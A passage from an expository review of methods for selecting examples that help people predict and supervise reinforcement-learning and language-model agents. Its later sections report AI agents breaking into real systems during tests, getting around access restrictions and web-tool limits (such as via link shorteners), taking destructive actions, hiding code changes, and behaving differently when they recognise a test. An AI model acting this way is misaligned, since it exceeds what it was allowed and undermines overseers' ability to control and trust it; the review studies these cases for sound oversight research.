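The advantage over random clips was significant only when participants compared the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir think the players trained for 200 and 400 games were too similar to tell apart with any clips, while those trained for 200 and 2,000 games were so different that random clips were enough. The first clips were particularly misleading for this last pair. The best player seemed to take more risks early in the game, and some viewers expected these risks to end its game sooner.

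In a second experiment, 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Both HIGHLIGHTS (odds ratio 3.06) and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5.15) did better than random clips, this time for all three pairs of players. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest players, with an odds ratio of 4.2. Participants often explained their choice between these two players by mentioning a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker one. Since participants apparently all saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, this advantage may come largely from that one clip.

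Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both experiments. For the easiest pair in the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did, but not significantly more accurate.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) compared important moments with typical behaviour more directly in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning and compared its clips with clips of states the agents were likely to visit during play. People who saw the important moments were better at choosing between Pac-Man agents and describing their strategies, and were more satisfied with the summaries. Huber and colleagues also combined the clips with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement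 Learning Agents* (2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with reward breakdowns.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of *From Actions to Words*, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, which show clips of important moments, with descriptions written by a language model. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video.

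### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues designed critical states to help a supervisor know when to step in. Before using the agent, she watches what it does in the states it treats as critical. If it acts correctly in all of them, she can leave it alone in similar situations later. She can also leave it alone when nothing is at stake. She should take control if a situation seems critical to her but is unlike any of the examples. For instance, if the examples show a car stopping at red lights and for pedestrians on a crossing, but never for someone crossing elsewhere, she should be ready to brake for jaywalkers.

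Huang and colleagues first tested this reasoning with 72 people and the game Pong. They made up sets of critical states, each with at most one error, instead of training an agent. Some participants saw a set with no errors. Others saw a set that lacked an important situation, included a harmless one, or showed the agent making a wrong move. A comparison group saw no examples and learned only that the agent won 95% of its games.

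Participants who saw a wrong move trusted the agent significantly less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. The other errors did not significantly change these ratings. People who saw sets with a missing or harmless state took over somewhat more often when the ball was about to reach the paddle, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Nearly half of those who saw the set with no errors still took control needlessly. They tended to take over less than people who knew only the 95% figure, so the examples may have reassured them a little. Still, many did not draw the conclusion the method depends on, though some may have just been cautious.

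The second study used real driving agents and had more encouraging results. Huang and colleagues trained one agent for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. Their overall records were similar, with the first crashing once every 700 steps on average and the second once every 640. But the second failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty participants judged both agents after seeing either ten critical states, one minute of continuous driving, or randomly selected states.

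Participants who saw critical states tended to trust the better agent more, but this difference was not statistically significant. However, they took over significantly more from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not. This is the best evidence that critical states help supervisors, because two agents with such similar crash rates would be hard to tell apart by ordinary watching.

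However, Huang and colleagues combined the answers for all the critical test situations, so their result shows that participants knew which agent needed more supervision, but not that they knew where it would fail. Seven of the nine test situations were critical, which favoured people who had just studied such situations. These people also took over from both agents less often than the other groups did. This is good if the agent can cope, but it could be dangerous with the worse agent, even though some of its crashes were unavoidable.

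### When the agent misjudges what is at stake

Both methods usually rely on the agent's own Q-values, and an agent that has learned badly can be wrong about which states matter. Suppose the toy car has learned that staying behind the braking lorry is worth 9, when the true value is −100. The importance of the state falls from 109.5 to 0.5, the same as for an empty road, so the summary will leave out the clip. The car will still change lane, because it values changing lane at 9.5. But if it valued staying at 10, it would drive into the lorry, and the state's importance would still be only 0.5, so the operator would not see the car's most dangerous mistake.

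Amir and Amir raise this problem themselves. In their first experiment, participants found HIGHLIGHTS clips significantly more helpful than the others only for the best player. This may be because the weaker players had less accurate Q-values, or because they had fewer skills to show, so all their clips looked much the same.

One solution is to use Q-values from a different agent. Torrey and Taylor judged the importance of a learner's situations using the Q-values of its fully trained teacher, and argue that the range of Q-values measures importance better when computed this way. Amir and Amir suggest combining the judgements of several agents. Both methods could reveal dangers that a weak agent has missed, but they don't help much if the agent is the best one available and the others miss the same dangers.

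Huang and colleagues instead treat the agent's misjudgements as useful evidence. If a car brakes hard when the road ahead is clear, an operator who knows how to drive can see that it has misjudged the situation. In their driving study, two of the worse agent's critical states were false alarms of this kind. They suspect that an agent that performs well despite having the wrong critical states will fail in situations outside its training, but they did not test this.

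Even accurate Q-values can mislead a supervisor, because they estimate how well each action will turn out if the agent stays in control. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out that the teacher's best action may be the wrong advice for a student who will not follow the rest of the teacher's strategy. The same problem arises when a person takes over from an agent. A car that can brake within a tenth of a second might safely follow a lorry very closely, so its Q-values would show little difference between staying close and dropping back. But the distance could matter a great deal to a human driver who suddenly takes the wheel.

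### Gaps that the operator has to notice

An operator can spot a wrong action by watching a clip, but to notice that an important situation is missing, she has to think of it herself. She then has to work out whether the examples she saw imply that the agent would handle it. Huang and colleagues call this mental burden the main drawback of their method. Their Pong participants did not trust the agent significantly less when a critical state was missing, even though the game has very few kinds of situation. Huang and colleagues think people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because the game is simple. A driver would have to consider far more possible gaps.

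A gap in the examples can also have several explanations. If none of ten clips shows the car stopping for a cyclist, the cause may be incorrect Q-values that imply cyclists are harmless. Or perhaps no cyclist appeared in the recordings, or the clustering grouped cyclists with pedestrians and only a pedestrian was shown. The operator would need to see the full list of critical states, or ask about cyclists specifically, to find out which. Huang and colleagues suggest predicting what people will wrongly infer from the examples and adding states, not necessarily critical ones, to correct those inferences.

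The clips can also start too late. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested whether people could find a fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Five graduate students looked for the cause with 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, sorted by importance, while eight used a tool that let them search for particular situations. Participants complained that the clips often showed moments close to a crash but did not always include what had triggered the change in behaviour.

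Four of the five students with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had included the right trigger among their guesses after watching two videos of the fault. Three of the five later rejected the correct answer for a more general one that was only partly right. The five students' average score fell from 2.0 to 1.4 out of 3, while the search group's average rose from 1.0 to 1.88. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and finding a hidden trigger is unusually demanding. But the participants' complaints point to a weakness of the method. The stakes may be highest just before a crash, after the agent has already made the decision that led to it. Longer clips would help, but they would leave room for fewer situations.

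### When two good agents look the same

Summaries of the most important moments may not help people choose between two competent agents. Both agents will probably rate the same emergencies as most important and handle them correctly, so their summaries may look almost identical even if the agents behave differently in many other situations. Amitai and Amir developed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS to show people these differences.

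The algorithm runs one agent, the Leader, in a simulator and checks at each step which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. If the two choose differently, the algorithm lets the Disagreer act for a few steps and records where it ends up. It then returns to the state where they disagreed and continues with the Leader until the next disagreement. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

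This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many do not matter. One car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, only for both to end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by where the agents are after h steps:

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|,

where s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer have reached. To compute V(s), they take each agent's highest Q-value in state s, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and add the two numbers together. If the cars end up in the same state, the importance is zero. It is high if both agents' Q-values rate one outcome as much better than the other. The summary shows the five most important disagreements, leaving out those that overlap too much, with both agents on the screen at once.

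Amitai and Amir tested the algorithm with Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They trained three agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Seventy-four participants saw either DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS summaries and chose the better agent from each pair. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs, but were no more confident. The HIGHLIGHTS group often underestimated the best agent. Some participants called it indecisive, probably because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

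The selection of moments may not explain all of this improvement. DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents starting from the same situation, whereas HIGHLIGHTS showed them in separate videos. Seeing the agents side by side might have helped regardless of how the algorithm chose the moments, but the experiment did not test this.

A second experiment tested whether people could recognise agents' preferences. Amitai and Amir trained three driving agents to prefer different things, such as keeping their distance from other cars or driving fast in the right-hand lane. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary and said which agent had more of a certain trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one of the two pairs of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane, which made it look like the other agent. On one question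 about the other pair, HIGHLIGHTS did better, though not significantly.

The formula may be poorly suited to differences in preference. Suppose a cautious car and a fast car disagree about whether to overtake, and each values its own outcome at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4. Both outcomes then total 1.3, so the disagreement has an importance of zero and will not be among the five shown. Yet a passenger choosing between the two cars would probably want to know about it.

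Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also object that DISAGREEMENTS treats every difference as one of ability. To find differences of preference, they look for cases where both agents are confident in their choices, value the starting state about equally, and value their own outcomes about equally. The overtaking example would meet the last condition, because each car values its own outcome at 0.9. Gajcin and colleagues then compare the outcomes statistically and describe the differences in words, for example that one agent prefers to end up at a higher speed. The distinction would also help an operator whose car receives a software update. Differences in ability would show her where to supervise the new version more or less closely than the old one, and differences in preference would show her where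 to expect it to drive in an unfamiliar but equally competent way.

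## The case for showing failures and rare situations

An operator supervises an agent because it fails in a few situations where she can do better, which suggests that her examples should come from those situations. Suppose a self-driving car gets through 990 of 1,000 junctions safely and fails at ten, all of them unmarked crossings with a low sun ahead. An operator who always leaves the car alone makes the right decision 990 times. Watching more successes would only confirm what she already does, but one clip of a failure could change her decision in the ten cases where it is wrong.

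But she has to see what the ten failures have in common. If she concludes from the clip that the car is unsafe at junctions, she may take over at all 1,000, and 990 of those takeovers will be unnecessary. She also needs to know when the car doesn't fail, so the clip would probably teach her more if she also saw the car give way correctly at the same crossing on a cloudy day.

Selecting clips by outcome also avoids relying on the agent's own Q-values, which can make critical-state methods miss a danger. A crash can be identified whatever value the agent gave to the action that caused it.

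Developers can often fix a failure they know about, though, and a clip of it would then teach operators about a fault the car no longer has. The failures that remain would be the ones nobody has found. This is a reason to prefer showing lasting limits, such as a camera that cannot see into the sun, over showing bugs the next update may remove.

### Four kinds of unusual case

A situation can be unusual because it is rare, it lies outside the agent's training, the agent is uncertain what to do, or the agent fails. These often occur together, but not always. A self-driving car may cope perfectly when a tyre bursts on a nearby vehicle, fail at the same crossing every morning, or drive into a lorry without showing uncertainty. Finding each kind of situation also requires a different method.

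One can find rare states by counting how often the agent visits each state and taking those with the lowest counts. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, do this with records that many agents can collect as they learn. Counting works in a simple game, but a car's camera hardly ever produces the same image twice, so a designer would first have to group similar images or estimate how familiar each one is. Sequeira and Gervasio note that a rare state may be a corner of a maze that is hard to reach and irrelevant to solving it, or a situation so bad for the agent that it has learned to avoid it. Counting single states can find either kind, whereas Kim and colleagues' criticisms favour whole groups of cases that the prototypes neglect.

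For uncertainty, Sequeira and Gervasio measure how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the N available actions:

ξ(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) / ln N.

This is the entropy of the policy divided by its highest possible value, so it lies between 0 and 1. With four actions, an agent that chooses one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time scores 0.12. One that divides its choices 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores 0.92. The critical states of Huang and colleagues score low and uncertain states score high, but both have the same problem with empty roads. An agent may vary its actions because it has not learned which is best, or because they are all equally good. A confident mistake scores close to 0, so it does not count as uncertain.

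The simplest way to find failures is to run the agent many times and keep the runs that end badly. A computer can easily simulate the 3,000 or so runs needed for a good chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure. For much rarer failures, it helps to choose each new test based on earlier results. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for testing autonomous machines without looking inside them. Any such search needs a definition of failure, which is easy to write for a crash but harder for something like frightening a cyclist.

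Situations outside the agent's training are the hardest to find, because recordings of its normal runs do not contain them. To find them, someone has to change the agent's surroundings, start it in a new place or steer it there.

### Mixing good moments with bad ones

Sequeira and Gervasio use the term "interestingness elements" for properties that may make part of an agent's history worth showing. Frequency and certainty each provide two, one for high values and one for low. Two more come from a state's value, V(s), the highest Q-value the agent has there. A state is a local minimum if its value is no higher than that of any state the agent might reach next, and a local maximum if its value is no lower. Minima tend to be bad situations that any move would improve, and maxima tend to be moments of success. Another element is the most likely sequence from a minimum to a maximum, which shows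 how the agent recovers from a bad situation.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these elements with three Frogger agents that had different weaknesses. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. The second averaged level 2.0 because it could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious on the road that it usually ran out of moves. The penalty for dying in the river was 10,000 points for the third agent and 200 for the others, so the third never entered the water and could not finish the first level.

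The researchers recruited 82 people and kept the answers of 77. Each participant saw six of eleven types of summary, with videos of all three agents side by side. Participants believed the agents were human players. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. Summaries that combined opposites, such as frequent and infrequent situations, had two clips of each, so they took no longer to watch. Participants judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and how much help it needed.

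The table compares participants' ratings of the three agents with the agents' actual results. The numbers are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that are as different as possible.

| Clips in the summary | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
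| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of the six | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw frequent situations accurately judged how far each agent could get but misjudged how much help it needed. People who saw infrequent situations did the reverse, and those who saw both did well on both questions. The combination also worked best when people judged where the overcautious agent needed practice. Their answers diverged from its record by 0.04 with both kinds of clips, 0.16 with frequent clips alone and 0.75 with infrequent clips alone. Clips of minima alone made the agents' weaknesses look too similar. These results favour including unusual cases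 in the summary alongside typical ones.

Mixing different kinds of clips did not always help, however. Clips of situations in which the agent was certain worked slightly better alone than combined with clips of situations in which it was uncertain, and showing one clip of each of the six kinds led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio think that so much variety confused viewers, and that viewers underestimated the agents because half the clips showed infrequent or difficult situations. With only one clip of each kind, viewers also had little chance to tell whether the agent usually behaved that way.

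The study did not test whether the differences between these divergences could be due to chance. It measured where an agent needed practice by counting its deaths in each region. The agent that avoided the river never died there, so a participant who correctly saw that it needed to learn to jump onto logs would have counted as wrong. The study also did not ask participants to predict a move or decide when to take over.

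### Sampling situations that produce a chosen behaviour

Instead of sorting through recordings, one can name a behaviour and look for realistic situations that cause it. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) developed *Bayes-TrEx* to do this for image classifiers. The user specifies a confidence c, such as 99% for "sphere", and the program draws images x from the distribution

p(x | f(x) = c) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = c | x),

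where f(x) is the classifier's confidence. This is a posterior distribution, meaning the distribution of images once we know how the classifier responds to them. The first factor on the right is how common an image is in ordinary data. The second is 1 if the classifier responds with exactly the chosen confidence and 0 if it does not.

A random search would almost never hit the exact value, so Booth and colleagues replace the second factor with a normal distribution centred on f(x), so that values close to it also score well. They set the standard deviation σ to 0.05. A smaller σ makes the match stricter and the search harder, while with a very large σ the search would return ordinary images.

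To find a classifier's confident mistakes, researchers removed every image of one class from the data. Any image that the classifier then confidently assigned to that class had to be an error. In one scene containing only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that it saw a sphere. When the researchers removed a small red cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1%. A test set of 10,000 handwritten digits contained 84 apparent confident errors, but 60 of those images were mislabeled. Collecting the cases that a test marks as failures, without checking them, can therefore produce misleading examples.

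Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to robots in *RoCUS*. Here t is a situation, such as a road with certain obstacles, and π(t) is how likely it is where the robot will work. The robot's trajectory is τ, and b(τ, t) is a number that measures some behaviour, such as how sharply it swerves. If the user asks for a value b*, the program samples from

p(t, τ | b̂ = b*) ∝ N(b*; b(τ, t), σ²) · p(τ | t) · π(t).

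The symbol b̂ stands for the behaviour measured with some tolerance. The first factor on the right is high if the robot's behaviour is close to the request, the second is the probability that the robot takes this trajectory in this situation, and the third is the probability of the situation. To draw samples, the program makes a small change to the current situation, runs the robot in it and recalculates the product. It moves to the new situation if the product rises, and sometimes if the product falls. After several thousand steps, the situations it visited follow the desired distribution.

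The tolerance σ determines how extreme the examples are. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one drive in 100 and makes a car swerve with a severity of 7, while a farm animal appears in one drive in 100,000 and causes a swerve of 10. On all other drives the car does not swerve. If the user asks for swerves of 10, a small σ gives mostly drives with farm animals, a larger σ gives mostly drives with pedestrians, and a very large σ gives mostly drives with no swerve. RoCUS sets σ indirectly through α, the share of ordinary runs whose behaviour is within √3σ of the request.

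| σ | α | What the sample contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | Almost only farm animals |
| 2 | About 1% | 99.6% pedestrians |
| 10 | 100% | 98% drives without a swerve |

Zhou and colleagues prefer likely situations to extreme ones. They argue that if a car will only drive in New York, it is more useful to know that it swerves a little for pedestrians than that it swerves wildly for farm animals at 60 miles an hour. They also criticise simulating many drives and keeping the worst, because the result depends on how many drives are simulated. A million drives would include about ten farm animals, so the five sharpest swerves would probably all be for animals, whereas 1,000 drives would probably include none, and all five would be for pedestrians.

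Researchers using RoCUS found that a navigation program steered close to obstacles because its training examples did, and that a robot arm reached targets on its left much better than those on its right. They fixed the arm by making it keep further away from a divider on the table. These findings are useful to developers, but the experiments with the two tools did not measure whether examples selected this way help other people predict a system's behaviour. An MIT News article about both tools does quote the view that people must above all be able "to anticipate and circumvent failures".

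An operator would also have to know which behaviour to ask for, so a fault that nobody has thought of could go unnoticed. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Bayes-TrEx rarely found realistic digits that a classifier rated as ambiguous. To check whether the search was at fault, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to be ambiguous, and the program found examples for all ten pairs of digits they tried. They concluded that the original classifier was rarely ambiguous about realistic digits. But they warn that finding no bad examples does not prove a system is sound, and that users who find none may trust it too much.

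### Steering an agent into unfamiliar states

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, by Frost, Watkins and colleagues, deals with places an agent does not normally go. A robot that always starts in the same room may take nearly the same route to its goal every time. Clips from these runs cannot show how it behaves in another room, no matter how they are selected.

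One method runs the agent in its training environment and pauses it at a random moment. A separate exploration policy then moves it for a fixed number of steps to an unfamiliar state, where the agent's own policy resumes and viewers watch what it does. Because the agent reaches this state by acting in the environment, the state must be possible. Placing the agent directly in a random state would be simpler, but many such states could never occur in practice.

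Ideally, the exploration policy would reach each state about as often as the agent will start there in later use. Frost and colleagues assume that nobody knows these frequencies and try to cover all reachable states evenly, though a user who knows more about them could favour likely states. In their experiment, a hand-written program picked a reachable position at random and walked the agent to it. The experiment therefore tested whether varied states help people, but not whether an agent can learn to find them.

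The grid world had four connected rooms. One group of participants watched ten random runs from the agent's usual starting room. A second group watched runs from the same room that contained the ten states with the lowest entropy, as in the critical-states method. A third group watched runs that continued from the new states. Each participant then answered ten questions on one of two tasks.

In the first task, participants saw the agent in a different room, where it usually failed, and tried to pick which of three videos showed what it really did next. One of the false videos always showed success, and the other showed a visibly different kind of failure. People were right 36% of the time after seeing the agent in new states, 15% after critical states and 4% after random runs. The advantage of the new states was statistically significant, but 36% is close to the 33% expected from guessing.

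The 4% is the most striking number because people would have done better by guessing. They had seen the agent succeed repeatedly and probably chose the video in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues had the impression that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Clips from new states seem to have prevented this mistake, but they did not clearly teach people what the agent would do instead, even though the clips showed it in the room they were asked about.

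The second task was to predict whether the agent would reach its goal from each of the four rooms. New states gave no significant advantage (69%, against 63% to 64% with the other clips). Each of the two agents in the study could succeed from only one room. If the questions covered the rooms about equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored around 75%, higher than any group's average.

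The method also has limits that watching more examples would not remove. It cannot reach a room that was walled off during training, and it does not show how a car will handle ice if every training road was dry. Frost and colleagues expect the method to help when a change affects only a few places, because the agent may then end up in a state that viewers have already seen.

### Searching for rare behaviour in language models

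Language-model agents can face far more kinds of situations than a robot in four rooms, so researchers use other models to look for failures. Anthropic's tool Petri has one model test another in long conversations with simulated users and software tools, then scores and summarises the results. *Petri 2.0* (2026) starts from 181 instructions, each describing a scenario to explore. The testing model can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else.

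Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built *Bloom* to measure a behaviour after someone has identified it. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as sabotaging a long task. Bloom then generates scenarios that might provoke it, runs them, and has a model score each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

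These tools can produce examples of failures that an operator might wait years to see. However, a model may behave more carefully if it recognises a test. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios to be more realistic and added a filter for implausible messages. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. The changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them.

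Petri's scores don't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use. Anthropic says the absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model took destructive actions in 18–25% of runs in one set of coding tests, while monitoring found that it got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. These are different behaviours, so the comparison is rough, but someone who had read only the test transcripts could badly overestimate the danger in everyday work.

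Other methods estimate the frequency directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful replies that a model gives very rarely. The researchers asked five models the same 313 harmful questions. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once, choosing the most likely words. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

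Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If p is the original model, q the altered one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer x and 0 for any other, the probability of harm for question c is

E over x drawn from q of [p(x|c) / q(x|c) · h(x)].

Suppose the altered model gives each harmful answer 100 times as often as the original. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/100. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.01 / 1,000, or one in 2,000. As few as 500 answers can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method is especially useful for teaching because it produces both a failure to show and an estimate of how rare it is. But the estimate applies only to the exact question, and harmless-looking changes of wording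 could shift it by several orders of magnitude.

To forecast the risk from questions that nobody has tried yet, Jones and colleagues convert the probability p that a question produces the bad behaviour into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest questions, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, n:

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n. This underestimated the probability for the worst question in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But ten questions are few to base a forecast on, and the method assumes that later questions will be of the same kind. Jones and colleagues applied it to power-seeking choices as well as dangerous information, whereas Angell and colleagues' experiments cover written replies, not long sequences of actions.

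Developers can also search records of what their agents have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three because it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Such searches can narrow millions of transcripts to a few cases, but they can only find incidents in the records they cover.

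No one appears to have tested whether reading the results of these searches makes people better at predicting a model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human scores on 40 transcripts and found a correlation of 0.86. This shows that the program can recognise a behaviour about as well as a person can, but it doesn't show whether readers learn when the behaviour will occur. A simple experiment could test this by giving one group transcripts from a search and another group the same number of random transcripts, then asking both to predict what the model does in new situations.

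### Published incidents as examples

Operators of language-model agents are most likely to see unusual examples in reports of real incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had reached real systems during safety tests. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

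Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour that may be closer to an operator's daily work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

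Such accounts can teach an operator that a kind of failure is possible and what it looks like. Before reading about the link shorteners, she might have assumed that an agent with a restricted web tool would stop at the restriction. Now she can check whether it found a way around it. Similarly, Anthropic wants its case studies of agents that altered records or hid changes to code to make abstract threats concrete enough to measure and guard against. But those case studies are meant for developers and evaluators, whereas an operator has to make a decision while the agent is working.

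A list of incidents does not show how often to expect one. Anthropic found three break-ins in its first search of 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Four in 481 million records would be one in 120 million. The first figure covers cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, while the second includes a huge number of records in which a break-in may have been impossible. Neither is the rate for a released model doing office work, partly because the tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into released models.

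Incident reports also leave out details that an operator could use. Anthropic's October report does not name the organisations involved and omits some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but the missing details may include those that would help a reader recognise a similar situation. Developers also choose which incidents to publish, and can only publish those they have found.

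To learn when to step in, an operator would need to compare these incidents with cases where Claude met a similar restriction and stopped or asked for permission. Incident reports would not normally include such cases, because nothing went wrong in them. A developer training operators could search the same records for these cases and present each failure alongside the most similar success.

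## The case for choosing examples by how the learner reasons

Two operators can watch the same clip and learn different amounts from it. Suppose a self-driving car speeds up to merge ahead of another vehicle. An operator who thought the car was timid will change her mind and expect different behaviour the next time it joins a motorway. An operator who already thought it was pushy will learn almost nothing. The clip's frequency, stakes and outcome are the same for both operators, so a developer who selects clips by those criteria cannot tell which operator needs it. The developer would also have to know what each operator believes and how she is likely to revise that belief.

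The lesson a viewer draws from even a well-matched pair of clips depends on how she reasons. If an operator sees the car fail at a crossing in low sun and succeed there on a cloudy day, she may conclude that the sun matters. But if the second clip also shows less traffic, she may attribute the difference to the traffic.

### Teaching someone who infers goals

A machine-teaching program needs a model of the learner to find the examples that best lead that learner to a known target. The model is a rule that predicts what the learner will conclude from any set of examples. Much of the research on teaching people about agents assumes that people learn by inverse reinforcement learning, in which they watch what an agent does and infer what it is trying to achieve. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) gives the example of a manager who sees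 a new worker arrive on time every day, infers that the worker values punctuality, and expects the same at other work events.

The assumption is attractive because goals carry over to new situations. These studies describe an agent's reward as a weighted sum of features,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_lφ_l,

where each feature φ measures something, such as how many actions the agent takes, and each reward weight w says how much the agent gains or loses from it. An operator who knew the weights could in principle predict the agent anywhere, by working out which behaviour earns the most. A handful of clips might then prepare her for thousands of situations.

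*Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* sets out the task as finding the set of demonstrations D that minimises

effort(D), subject to π\*(r(D)) = π\*(r\*).

Here r\* is the agent's true reward function, r(D) is the one the learner would infer from D, and π\*(r) is the best policy for a reward function r. Effort could be the number of clips. The learner only needs to infer weights that lead to the same behaviour as the true ones. But the program has to know the true reward function and how the learner reasons. Getting the learner's reasoning right is the harder problem, because there is no specification of how a person reasons.

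### How a detour reveals the cost of mud

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a robot that delivers packages across a grid. It loses 1 point for each action and another 3 for crossing mud. In the first clip, a patch of mud lies on the direct route, and the robot takes two extra actions to go round it. In the second, there are two patches and the detour would take four extra actions, so the robot goes straight through. Lee explains in AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024) that the robot crosses a long stretch of mud along its shorter axis. It therefore loses 3 extra points for one mud crossing instead of 4 for the detour.

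A viewer who knows that each action carries a penalty of 1 can now estimate the penalty for crossing mud. The robot took two extra actions to avoid one crossing, so the penalty must be at least 2. It crossed the mud when a detour would have taken four extra actions, so the penalty is at most 4.

A program can do this for any clip by comparing the route the robot chose with an alternative it rejected. The chosen route must earn at least as much reward:

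w · (μ_chosen − μ_rejected) ≥ 0,

where w is the list of reward weights and μ is the list of totals for each feature along a route. Suppose the direct route takes five actions in both clips.

| Clip | Chosen route | Rejected route | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes round the mud | 0 crossings, 7 actions | 1 crossing, 5 actions | −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0 |
| Robot goes through the mud | 1 crossing, 5 actions | 0 crossings, 9 actions | w_mud − 4w_action ≥ 0 |

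With w_action = −1, the constraints become w_mud ≤ −2 and w_mud ≥ −4. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the points that satisfy each constraint lie on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more weights, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the region on one side is called a half-space. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change what the robot does, so only their ratios matter. Lee and colleagues therefore scale the weights to form a vector of length 1, which places every possible set of three weights on the surface of a sphere.

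The weights that satisfy all of a clip's constraints form its behaviour equivalence class, which is the set of reward functions that would make the robot's behaviour in the clip the best choice. A clip with a smaller set rules out more reward functions.

How much a clip rules out also depends on what the viewer has already seen. Suppose she starts out thinking that every penalty for mud from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If she sees the crossing first, it rules out everything above 4, or 60% of the range. If she has already seen the detour, which rules out everything below 2, the crossing rules out 75% of what remains. Seeing the same detour again would rule out nothing more.

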